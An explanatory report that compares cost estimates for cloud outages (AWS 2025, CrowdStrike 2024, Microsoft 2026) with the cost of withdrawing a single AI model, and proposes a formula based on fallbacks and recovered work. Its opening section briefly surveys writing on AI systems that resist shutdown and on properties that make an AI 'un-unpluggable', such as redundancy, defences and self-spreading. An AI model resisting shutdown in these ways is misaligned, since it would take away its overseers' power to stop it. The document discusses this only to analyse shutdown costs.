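# Why cloud outage costs are a poor measure of the cost of shutting down an AI model

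## What outage loss figures count, and what changes when only one model stops

In cloud computing, businesses rent servers, storage and software from a provider, and many unrelated businesses share the same machines. A cloud outage is a failure of that shared infrastructure (servers, storage, networking, or the name lookup that computers use to find one another) that stops many of their services at once. After a large outage, analysts and insurers publish estimates of the loss, commonly in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

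AI models run on the same cloud infrastructure. After training a model, a developer runs it to answer requests, which engineers call inference. In a model withdrawal, a company or government stops inference from one named model, temporarily or permanently, while other models and the cloud keep running. The reason may be safety, law, or the expense of keeping an old model running. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw a model will want to know the cost, but direct measurements are scarce, so outage figures are the obvious substitute.

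### The inference from outages to AI

Most academic writing on shutting down AI concerns systems that resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the debate, in which sceptics about catastrophic risk object that people could turn off a misbehaving system, and others reply that it may be hard to design a competent system that allows this. The cost of a shutdown is a separate matter, because whether a model resists being turned off does not determine how much its users would lose without it.

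Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* discusses the cost of shutting down an AI. It grew out of a visit to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, where officials wanted to know whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The essay lists six properties that make a system "un-unpluggable". Five belong largely to the system itself: rapid gains in power, gains or aims that nobody notices, redundancy, defences, and the ability to spread. The sixth is society's dependence on the system. Sourbut compares this to being "too big to fail": other valuable things come to rely on the system, so removing it damages them too. This makes people less willing to unplug it and gives those who would be harmed a reason to fight the decision. Sourbut expected dependence, emotional as well as economic, to be the most immediate obstacle to unplugging AI, but the essay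 does not estimate how much the damage would cost.

Safety engineers have described the same reluctance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method for tracing accidents to failures of control, has a category for people who know they should take an AI system offline and will not do it. Their firm may earn its revenue through the system, a critical service may run on it, investors may object, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also say that dependence creates pressure to keep a system running, but they add that working alternatives and retained human expertise lower the cost of an interruption.

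Journalists have linked reliance on AI to outages. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted an estimated 1,000 companies. John McManus, in The Irish Times' *The internet broke again and we all shrugged*, wrote that the costs could run into the billions, and doubted that the public would keep shrugging off outages once AI is "deeply embedded into every aspect of our lives". The Irish Times (2024) had made a similar point after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In an Egypt Independent report on the Amazon outage, Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University said that a firm that uses AI to make its decisions will perform worse when it cannot reach the AI. The trade press has gone a little further. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites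 a technology outage of November 2025, with losses put at $5 billion to $15 billion, in an argument about the danger of relying on a few similar AI models.

None of these writers equates the cost of an outage with the cost of switching off an AI, and no one else appears to have done so outright. Readers may still infer that the costs would be about the same, because businesses have built AI into their work much as they earlier built in the cloud, and a day-long cloud failure causes enormous losses. Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion also assumes that the two events stop the same activities and leave people equally stuck.

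### What stops when each layer fails

An online shop might have an AI help desk that answers questions about sizes, deliveries and returns. The help desk runs on several layers of technology, and the damage from a fault depends heavily on how far down it occurs.

The bottom layer is the data centre and the network, including the buildings, power, cooling and cables. If this layer fails, the whole shop stops working. Customers cannot load the site, staff cannot see the stock records, and losing the help desk is a minor problem by comparison. Every other tenant of the data centre also goes down unless it keeps a working copy of its systems elsewhere.

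Basic cloud services come next: rented servers, storage, databases and name lookup. These can fail even when the hardware is working, and the effect on the shop is much the same as a power cut. McManus attributes the October 2025 outage to a faulty update to the domain name system, the internet's address book.

The layer above these is model serving, the software and specialised chips that load a model and pass requests to it. A serious fault here usually causes a provider outage, an unplanned failure that makes all or most of one AI company's models unavailable. The shop's customers can still browse, pay and receive their parcels, but the help desk stops answering until the shop sends the questions to another company's model or to its own staff.

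The model is a separate layer because one serving system normally runs several models. When a company withdraws a single model, the shop can often switch its help desk to another of the company's models by changing a setting. Someone then has to check that the new model describes the returns policy correctly. The application, here the help desk program, is the top layer, and a bug in it affects one shop.

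Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, describes the chain in more detail, from the machines that print chips to business applications, and notes that the links are not strictly linear. It also puts outages and revoked models in the same family of events, with the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its example. This grouping makes sense for an insurer, since in both cases a client loses access to something it was using, but it is less helpful for judging the size of the loss.

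A failure in one of these layers also affects the layers above it. ChatGPT went down with Amazon's cloud, but withdrawing a chatbot does not take down cloud storage or card payments. The cost of a cloud outage therefore includes some AI losses and many unrelated ones, such as those from the delayed flights and deliveries in October 2025. Withdrawing a model could still cost more than a cloud outage of the same length. A widely used model may run in several clouds and many regions, so its withdrawal can affect, as Laux and colleagues put it, "potentially all users of a given AI model at one time", including those a regional fault would have missed.

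AI can also be central to a business. *FinOps for Resiliency*, guidance from the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology spending, describes a retailer whose AI recommendations drive 35% of the purchases made from its product pages. If the model fails, sales fall across the whole site. But they would fall by the full 35% only if none of those customers bought anything when shown a plain list of best-sellers instead. That list is a fallback, which is whatever a user turns to when a model is gone, whether another model, older software or human work. Retained value is the share of a use's normal value, from 0 to 1, that the fallback still delivers. A cloud outage tends to push retained value towards zero because fallbacks such as the best-seller list, which is on the same servers, fail along with the model.

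When a cloud outage takes down a shop's checkout and its AI help desk together, the lost revenue doesn't show what the help desk was worth. Arguably none of the loss is due to the help desk, since nobody could have paid anyway. A similar problem arose in an insurance case after Hurricane Katrina, which *The Basic Business Interruption Book* (Glynn, Taylor and Nock, 2020) recounts. The storm damaged a New Orleans hotel and emptied the city around it. The insurers argued that even an undamaged hotel would have had no guests, and a London court essentially agreed. The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2021, so it no longer settles what an insurer owes, but its reasoning about causes still shows why the AI's share can't be separated from an outage total. The relevant comparison for a withdrawal is between a world with the model and a world without it, with the checkout working in both.

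### What goes into a loss figure

An estimate of outage losses usually starts with lost sales. An analyst may also add the wages of staff who cannot work, the engineers' time spent on recovery, refunds and service credits, and the later loss of customers. Estimates differ in which of these they include, and even more in what they subtract.

The simplest method, used by FinOps Foundation, multiplies the value of a transaction by the number of transactions affected. In its example, an online shop takes 200 orders a minute at $75 each, and its payment gateway fails for 30 minutes while the storefront stays up. Four in five orders fail, which makes 4,800 failed orders and a "cost of failure" of $360,000. FinOps Foundation says this is a planning estimate, not an accounting figure. It is a gross loss because it counts the full value of every failed order. Some of those customers will have tried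 again later. The shop also still has the goods it did not sell, so even a permanently lost sale costs it less than $75.

Loss adjusters, who settle insurance claims, have to be stricter. Glynn and colleagues describe the usual calculation. The adjuster estimates the revenue the business would have earned, subtracts what it did earn, and multiplies the shortfall by the rate of gross profit. Adding any extra spending that kept revenue from falling further, such as overtime or subcontracting, and subtracting the costs the business was spared gives the net loss to that business. Glynn and colleagues regard the cover for extra spending as arguably the most important part of a policy, because a firm that keeps serving its customers stops losing money once the repair is done, while a firm that can't may also lose the customers, and its losses can then continue for years.

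A loss is deferred when people make up the interrupted activity later. For the forensic accountants MDD, the central difficulty in manufacturing claims is telling whether a stoppage destroyed sales or only delayed delivery. The answer depends largely on whether production capacity or demand was limiting the business. A half-busy factory can add a shift to catch up, but one already running day and night has no spare hours. Economists call this catching up "production recapture". Some help desk questions are deferred and others are lost. A customer asking about a refund will probably write again tomorrow, but one who wanted to know whether a coat runs small may have bought a different coat by then.

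When that customer buys from a competitor, the shop loses a sale, the competitor gains one, and the economy as a whole loses very little. The US National Academies therefore count indirect gains as well as indirect losses from disasters. The same caution applies to losses at companies that sell computing. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports estimates of revenue lost to data-centre downtime that range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. It cites Jason Hoffman of the data-centre builder Switch as saying that the main financial damage is expensive capacity earning nothing. When a model is withdrawn, the chips need not stand idle, because their owner can load a different model onto them the same afternoon.

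The last figure is the insured loss, the part that insurance pays after waiting periods, limits and exclusions. It can be a small fraction of the total. Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, compares total losses of about $5.4 billion from the CrowdStrike failure with insured claims of roughly $800 million. McManus wrote of billions for the Amazon outage, while CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million. Both could be right because they measure different things, but readers can seldom tell from a headline which one it gives.

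### The cost of a halt

The quantities above fit into one sum, which works for an outage and for a withdrawal alike:

**Cost of a halt = sum over uses of [switching cost + hours × value per hour × (1 − retained value) × (1 − share made up later)]**

A use is one job somebody does with the system, such as answering the shop's customers. Value per hour is what that job is normally worth to the user, minus the costs that stop when the job stops. Switching cost is the one-off expense of moving to a fallback: changing settings, retesting, retraining staff and, in regulated trades, getting the replacement certified. The first bracket leaves only the value that the fallback fails to deliver, and the last bracket removes any value people recover afterwards.

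Suppose a firm does work worth $10,000 an hour, and everything connected with that work runs in one cloud. The cloud fails for 12 hours and the firm has no fallback, so it loses $120,000 of value. Over the following days it makes up half of that, so the outage costs $60,000.

Now the cloud stays up and the firm loses only its AI model, again for 12 hours. Another model does the job 90% as well, which leaves a $12,000 shortfall. The firm makes up half of that too, and spends $5,000 on switching models, so the total cost is $11,000.

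In the last variant, the model is unavailable for 240 working hours, or six 40-hour weeks. The fallback is as good as before, but staff cannot work overtime for six weeks, so none of the lost work is made up. The missing tenth is worth $240,000, and the $5,000 switching cost brings the total to $245,000.

| Event (invented) | Hours | Retained value | Share made up later | Switching cost | Total cost |
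|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Short model withdrawal | 12 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| Long model withdrawal | 240 | 0.9 | 0 | $5,000 | $245,000 |

So the outage figure overstates the cost of the short withdrawal more than fivefold and understates the cost of the long one about fourfold. If none of the loss is made up later, the withdrawal costs more than the outage after 55 working hours. Cloud outages normally end within hours or days because everyone involved is trying to end them. A withdrawal is deliberate and may have no end date, so a small hourly loss can add up.

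Scaling the outage loss up to the longer period does not make the comparison accurate. Six weeks with no fallback and nothing made up later would cost this firm $2.4 million, nearly ten times the cost of the long withdrawal. Carrying over the outage's total loss therefore underestimates the cost of the withdrawal, while carrying over its hourly rate overestimates it.

The result depends mostly on retained value. If the replacement model did the job half as well as the original, the six-week withdrawal would cost $1,205,000. If it did the job 99% as well, the withdrawal would cost $29,000. Switching cost is a small part of the total in both cases, but it could be the largest part for a hospital that had to recertify a diagnostic tool.

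Research on disasters gives some support to the 90% figure, since it suggests that people find substitutes on a large scale. Rose (2018), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, compares the actual loss with the largest loss that could have occurred if nobody had adapted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the rapid relocation of businesses from the World Trade Center area cut the potential loss by 72%. REMI's *Modeling Economic Resilience to Disasters* (2019) gives the underlying figures. If every firm in the area had gone out of business, $43 billion of output would have been lost, but the loss was about $12 billion because most reopened elsewhere within two to four months. For a nine-month closure of a major US seaport, Rose reports a possible reduction of up to 66%, mainly through rerouting ships, drawing on stocks and rescheduling production. These percentages combine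 retained value with work made up later, and they come from economic models of physical disasters, so they can't be applied directly to software. Changing a model is surely quicker than moving an office, but each user has to find out whether the new model does the job as well.

Outsiders would struggle to find this out for them. Laux and colleagues point out that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily show what for. It also cannot easily show whether the AI works alongside staff or has replaced them, which matters because a firm that has let its help desk staff go has a much poorer fallback than one that kept them.

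Retained value also depends on which other models are stopped. The 90% in the example assumes that a comparable model is still running. A class-wide halt stops a whole category of AI work, such as all frontier training or all inference above some capability level, so it may stop the comparable models too. The firm would then have to fall back on weaker models, older software and people.

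## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted online services around the world for most of a day. It began in us-east-1, a group of data centres in northern Virginia on which much of the internet relies. McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025) counts 142 affected AWS services, 4,000 delayed flights, and 11 million people reporting trouble with more than 2,500 companies. Estimates of the cost run from $38 million to "hundreds of billions". They cover different losses, very little of which depended on an AI model.

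### How an empty address record stopped the region

DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out and uses inside many of its own services. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS). The machines behind its name change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and a second program, the DNS Enactor, applies each plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so that updates continue if one breaks.

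On the night of the outage two of these copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date, so nothing prevented this.
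4. The faster Enactor finished its round and ran a routine clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the plan that had just come into force.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The bug was already in the automation, and this particular sequence of badly timed events triggered it, though press reports often blamed a faulty update.

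Name lookup failed at 2:48 am in Virginia. Engineers found the cause within an hour and had restored the records by 5:25 am. In the meantime, customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those. Problems continued after the records were restored, but if they had ended then, most Americans would have been asleep throughout the outage.

The outage continued because of EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but to start a new one, AWS needs a current "lease" on the physical machine underneath. The system that renews these leases every few minutes depends on DynamoDB, and many leases expired during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and admits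 that its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 7:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting the machines that manage the leases.

By 8:28 am the leases were back, but a second backlog had formed, of network settings, so new servers started up without a working connection. Load balancers spread traffic across servers and drop any that fail a health check. The new servers alternately failed and passed this check, so the load balancers kept removing working equipment. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 12:36 pm. AWS dates the end of the event to 5:20 pm, fourteen and a half hours after it started, although some customers' data warehouses stayed down until the next morning.

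### Four figures for one outage

Four estimates dominated the coverage. One came from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud downtime and published *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). CyberCube made another for insurers. ConsumerAffairs' *Massive AWS outage snarls the internet overnight* (2025) included an hourly figure from the design agency Tenscope. The largest came from Mehdi Daoudi, chief executive of the internet-monitoring firm Catchpoint.

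| Maker | Figure | Whose loss | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $500–650 million | US companies | Its own monitoring of cloud services |
| CyberCube | $38–581 million | Insurers | A model of which organisations use which cloud |
| Tenscope | About $75 million an hour | Eight companies | Annual revenue divided by 8,760 hours |
| Daoudi | "Hundreds of billions" | Everyone | None given |

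Parametrix tracks more than 7,000 providers of online services and saw disruption at about 30% of them. It divides the outage into two phases. The first lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes, and core services failed for most customers in the region, but it was night in the United States. The second lasted seven and a half hours and mainly hurt companies that needed extra servers for the morning rush, such as those in transport, trading and logistics. A firm with a fixed set of servers might have noticed nothing during the second phase.

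CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m* describes the total as lost revenue and disruption. Parametrix does not explain how it converts hours of downtime into dollars, or whether it subtracts sales that customers made up later. It also has a commercial interest, and its post ends by promoting the kind of policy it sells. Even so, its estimate is plausible when compared with an older one. Fortune (2021) cites an estimate by the cyber-risk firm Cyence that a four-hour AWS outage in 2017 cost S&P 500 companies about $150 million, or $37.5 million an hour. Spread over the two phases of the 2025 outage, Parametrix's estimate comes to between $50 million and $65 million an hour for all US companies.

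The top of CyberCube's range is similar, but the range covers only what insurers would pay. CyberCube thought the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations, more than 2,000 of them large. It still expected insured losses to fall near the bottom of the range because the outage was short, Amazon would probably compensate customers, and some firms would decide that a claim was not worth the trouble. Waiting periods also reduce what insurers pay. Zywave's *AWS Outage Could Be a Moderate Loss for Insurers and Reinsurers* (2025) reports that platforms were down for between five and 24 hours, while cyber policies typically start covering business interruption only after eight to 12 hours. A company that lost six hours of trade could therefore lose a lot of money without having any insured loss.

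Headlines reported the same estimate of insured losses in different ways. Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025) used the likelier end of the range and kept the word "insured". Intelligent Insurer's *Amazon outage could cost business as much as $581m* (2025) used the high end, about fourteen times larger, and presented it as the cost to business.

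### Dividing a year's revenue by its hours

Tenscope estimated each company's hourly loss by dividing its revenue for the previous year by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Amazon's 2024 revenue was $638 billion, according to Publishers Weekly, which works out to $72,831,050 an hour, exactly Tenscope's figure for Amazon. The other seven companies (Snapchat, Zoom, Roblox, Fortnite, Canva, Slack and Reddit) together add only $2.6 million an hour, so Amazon accounts for more than 96% of the headline figure.

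But Amazon's revenue includes much more than sales on its American website. In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon earned 23% of its revenue from its international segment and 15% from AWS. Online sales made up about 40% of the total, according to Publishers Weekly. Tenscope's method assumes that all of this revenue stopped, including the fees other companies pay to rent Amazon's cloud. Even the shopping site didn't stop completely. PC Gamer's *Estimates on the financial impact of yesterday's AWS outage* describes looking for graphics cards there that day and finding some, despite some trouble with the site.

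The method works less well for subscriptions. Zoom and Slack collect most of their money monthly or yearly, so they lose almost no revenue during an hour of downtime. They may later give refunds or lose customers, but dividing revenue by hours doesn't measure those losses. The method also gives 3 am the same value as noon, counts sales instead of profit, and treats every delayed purchase as a lost one. Leaving out the thousands of affected companies that are not on the list lowers the estimate, as does leaving out users' losses, such as those of a business that couldn't hold a meeting on Zoom and may have lost far more than Zoom did.

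Tenscope's hourly figure, multiplied by fourteen and a half hours, comes to about $1.1 billion for eight companies, well above Parametrix's estimate for all US companies. Amazon's accounts can't show which estimate is more accurate. Amazon reported sales of $213.4 billion for the quarter that contained the outage, up 14% on the year before. Tenscope's estimated loss for Amazon over the whole outage would be 0.5% of those sales, too little to be noticeable in a quarter's growth.

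### Where "hundreds of billions" came from

The largest figure comes from a single statement that Daoudi sent to CNN, in which he said the cost would "easily reach into the hundreds of billions" (quoted in Deseret News, 2025). He offered no calculation, but attributed the cost to millions of people being unable to do their jobs and to businesses, from airlines to factories, having stopped or delayed their operations.

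Other outlets then changed the remark as they repeated it. Deseret News introduced it as an estimate of "billions of dollars", directly above the quotation that put it a hundred times higher. Slashdot attributed "perhaps billions in damages" to one analyst. CU Boulder (2025), introducing an interview with one of its computer scientists, attributed the larger figure to "some experts", in the plural. Storyboard18's *Major AWS outage caused 'hundreds of billions' in financial losses* (2025) reported a forecast made during the outage as a loss that had already happened.

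Daoudi's own reasoning can be used to test the number. If an idle worker costs $50 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $400. At that rate, a loss of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would require 500 million people, roughly three times the American workforce, to do no work all day.

Even a deliberately exaggerated calculation gives a total below Daoudi's figure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey by the software company New Relic in which the average cost of a high-impact business outage was $1.85 million an hour. If all of CyberCube's 2,000 large organisations had lost that much for the full fourteen and a half hours, the total would be about $54 billion. Most of them were down for much less time. Daoudi's figure is best read as meaning "a lot", and it shouldn't be the starting point for any estimate about AI.

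### Which of these losses would follow from halting one model

If Amazon Web Services had stayed up on 20 October and one AI model had stopped instead, most of the services disrupted that day would have run as usual.

**Payments.** Venmo, the trading app Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all had problems, and TechRadar (2025) reported a spike in complaints about Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. To make a payment, a bank looks up a balance, changes it and notifies another bank, none of which needs a language model. Banks use machine learning to catch fraud, but typically through specialised models that they or the card networks run. A bank that had sent its fraud checks through the halted model could fall back on fixed rules and have staff review the doubtful cases, though some payments would be slower.

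**Shopping.** People could not order groceries on Instacart, and users of the McDonald's app reported trouble, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Losing an AI model could cost such businesses some sales, as in the example of the shop with an AI help desk, but their checkouts would keep working.

**Messaging** would hardly change. Signal, Slack and Snapchat need storage and a network to deliver messages, and users who lost AI summaries could still read their conversations.

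Login failures matter more than most lists of the outage's effects suggest, because people who can't sign in can't reach their fallback either. For about an hour and a half, some AWS customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their systems, and for nearly three hours they could not open a support case. Callers to businesses that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or dead air, and some of the human agents could not log in to answer them. A shop that used Connect and had an AI help desk might have lost both the AI and its human backup on the same morning. If only the AI model were halted, the phones would still work, but with longer queues.

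**Smart-home devices** failed because manufacturers route even simple commands through the cloud. Ring doorbells went down, and Heise's *AWS Outage* mentions owners of internet-connected mattresses who lost sleep. Changing a mattress's temperature does not require a language model, so halting one need not disrupt it. Amazon's Alexa is harder to classify because newer versions use large language models to understand requests. Halting one of those models could make Alexa worse at conversation or stop it from responding for a time, depending on whether Amazon had another model ready.

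The outage affected government sites, including that of HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority. Tax records and online forms would stay up if an AI model were shut down, because they are ordinary databases and web pages. An office that used the model to sort letters or answer questions would fall behind on that work.

**AI tools** are the only kind of service affected by the outage that would clearly suffer a similar loss if a model were shut down. ITPro's *The AWS outage brought much of the web to its knees* lists the AI search tool Perplexity among the affected services, and ChatGPT and AI coding tools also had trouble. During the outage the models still worked, but applications could not reliably reach the databases and servers around them. If OpenAI instead halted one model, ChatGPT could still open, recognise its users and answer them with another. Perplexity and many coding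 tools offer models from several companies, so their users could switch to a different one. The loss would be serious for people who had built something that worked only with the halted model. For everyone else, it would depend on how much worse the replacement was.

### A scaled estimate

Parametrix's figure has no separate entry for AI. Using it to estimate the cost of halting one model for the same length of time requires three assumptions: what share of the lost activity needed an AI model, what share of that ran on the model in question, and what share of that had no fallback. The last share is a crude version of retained value in the cost formula because it treats every fallback as either perfect or useless.

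Each row of the table starts from $575 million, the midpoint of Parametrix's range. The middle row uses 10%, 30% and 20%, all of which are guesses. The 10% is probably too high for October 2025, because the companies Parametrix names are mostly games, payment apps, streaming services, ride-hailing and restaurants, and few of them needed a language model to serve their customers. The 30% would fit a popular model with several strong rivals, and the 20% would fit a case where most users could switch within hours.

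| Case | Needed AI | Ran on this model | Had no fallback | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 10% | 5% | $57,500 |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | 20% | $3.45 million |
| High | 40% | 60% | 50% | $69 million |

The high answer is 1,200 times the low one, although none of the assumptions is absurd. The uncertainty in Parametrix's own estimate matters little by comparison, since the middle answer is $3 million starting from $500 million and $3.9 million starting from $650 million. The choice of headline figure matters much more. Applying the same middle shares to $200 billion, the low end of Daoudi's remark, gives a cost of $1.2 billion for halting one model for a day.

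The estimate leaves out switching costs and users in other countries or on other clouds. It also covers only fourteen and a half hours, while a withdrawal may last for months. A 30-day halt is about 50 times as long, which would raise the middle estimate to roughly $170 million if nobody who lacked a fallback on the first day found one during the month. Some surely would, so $170 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for this group of companies, at least under the middle assumptions.

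### The growth of AI since the outage

One objection is that these assumptions describe 2025, and businesses now use AI for far more of their work. The estimate that AI accounts for a tenth of the lost activity may therefore be badly out of date.

Wider use of AI can raise the estimate only by a limited amount, because the first share cannot exceed 100%. If all the losses in the AWS outage had depended on some AI model, and the other two shares stayed at their middle values, the estimate would be $34.5 million, which is ten times the original and 6% of Parametrix's total. As AI use grows, the cost of losing all AI models rises much faster than the cost of losing one of several.

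The other shares may change, though. If enough companies replaced their staff with AI to raise the share with no fallback from 20% to 60%, again assuming that everything depends on AI, the estimate would be $103.5 million. More competing models would lower it, provided that customers had tested them. Growth also adds users whom the AWS outage didn't affect, and the calculation has no starting figure for them. The objection is therefore right that the 2025 figure is too small a base for a widely used model today, but the full cost of a cloud outage would not necessarily be a better one.

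Between 12 and 14 November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for about 38 hours, with severe disruption for 18 of them. The failure took down Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot along with email and documents, and Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected organisations. If dependence on AI had transformed the cost of outages, this one could reasonably be expected to show it. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports that CyberCube expected insured losses below $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million. That limit is lower than the one it gave for the AWS outage a year earlier, even though this failure lasted well beyond the usual waiting periods. CyberCube noted that the reported effects were inconvenience and lost productivity, and that workarounds were widely available. But the insurance broker Acrisure estimated losses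 of $700 million.

Estimates of the wider economic cost are larger. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the US cost of that month's technology failures at more than $6 billion. That total also covers failures that disrupted air travel and banking, so the losses from Copilot's outage can't be separated from the rest. Kevin Sylwester, an economist quoted in Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), doubted that the Microsoft outage would be visible in macroeconomic data six months later if activity recovered quickly and it remained an isolated event.

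## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest US companies, roughly nine times the midpoint of its later estimate for the AWS outage. Only one supplier's program was at fault, but customers also lost the computers it ran on, which accounts for most of the damage. The case is therefore not strong evidence that losing a single piece of software is expensive.

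### How one file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, a program that runs on each machine, regularly receives files from CrowdStrike describing suspicious behaviour to look for. These files contain settings, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of the sensor released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed it information supplied only 20 values.

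For months this did no harm, because every rule of the new type accepted anything in the 21st field and the sensor never had to look it up. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it also assumed 21 values.

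When an ordinary program makes this kind of mistake, Windows closes it and keeps running. But Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Security companies accept this risk because software in the kernel can monitor the whole machine, starts early enough to catch malware that loads before other programs, and is hard for an intruder to switch off.

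CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline at the time. Customers could normally guard against a bad release by keeping their sensors a version or two behind the latest, but that choice did not cover these files. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages.

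Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the failure affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by many enterprises that run critical services.

### Why the repair took days

Withdrawing the file did not help many of the computers that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in start-up, so these machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) describes a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file. A technician had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the bad file.

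Microsoft soon released a tool that automated these steps from a USB stick (*KB5042429*). Someone still had to take the stick to each machine, and a computer with an encrypted disk might also need a long recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not access their keys because of the outage itself. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

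### Parametrix's $5.4 billion

Parametrix published *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) on 24 July, while some customers were still repairing machines. It estimates that the loss fell very unevenly across industries.

| Industry | Estimated direct loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.938 billion | 36% |
| Banking | $1.149 billion | 21% |
| Airlines (six companies) | About $860 million | 16% |
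| Manufacturing | $36 million | Under 1% |
| All others (by subtraction) | About $1.4 billion | 26% |

Health care and banking together bore 57% of the loss but earn only 20% of the revenue of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue. Manufacturing, the largest sector by revenue, lost the equivalent of about six minutes of sales. Parametrix gives an average loss of $44 million "per Fortune 500 company", but this must be the average for the quarter of these companies that the failure affected. Spread over all the companies, the loss would be about $11 million each.

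The $5.4 billion is a modelled estimate, not a sum of losses that companies reported. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) lists its inputs as records of past cloud service performance, experience with interruption losses, and live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses. As with the AWS estimate, it does not give the formula that converts these inputs into dollars. The monitoring is most informative about technology firms, but most of the estimated loss fell on hospitals, banks and airlines.

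The estimate leaves out Microsoft, because it was a key player in the event, and every organisation outside the Fortune 500, which means small businesses, public bodies and nearly all foreign companies. It also leaves out knock-on losses at firms that depended on the affected ones. These omissions make it too low as a worldwide figure. On the other hand, Parametrix does not mention subtracting deferred losses.

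Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It took that ratio from past studies and attributed it to big companies' low policy limits and the large share of any loss they agree to bear themselves. Fortune (2024) reports two other estimates of the insured loss: $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, and $400 million to $1.5 billion from CyberCube. The three ranges overlap considerably, though they cover slightly different sets of companies.

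No cloud provider caused the CrowdStrike failure, although people often quote the $5.4 billion figure beside the cost of cloud outages. Microsoft's cloud had a separate fault in the central United States on 18 July. Rented cloud servers crashed if they ran Windows and Falcon, but the many that run Linux kept working. On the day of the failure, 700 of the technology companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some cloud outages have produced more than 1,000 such reports. Hospitals, by contrast, had heavy losses from CrowdStrike and are less exposed to failures at the big cloud providers. Parametrix therefore advised insurers not to use the CrowdStrike failure as their main evidence for modelling cloud outages, and this advice applies even more strongly to modelling the loss of an AI model.

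### Delta's $500 million

Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue* describes a regulatory filing in which Delta Air Lines itemized its loss. Delta estimated that it had lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation to passengers, and had spent another $170 million, mainly on reimbursing passengers' expenses and on crews. It saved $50 million on fuel because it cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, so its net loss was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Reports of a $550 million loss leave out the fuel savings.

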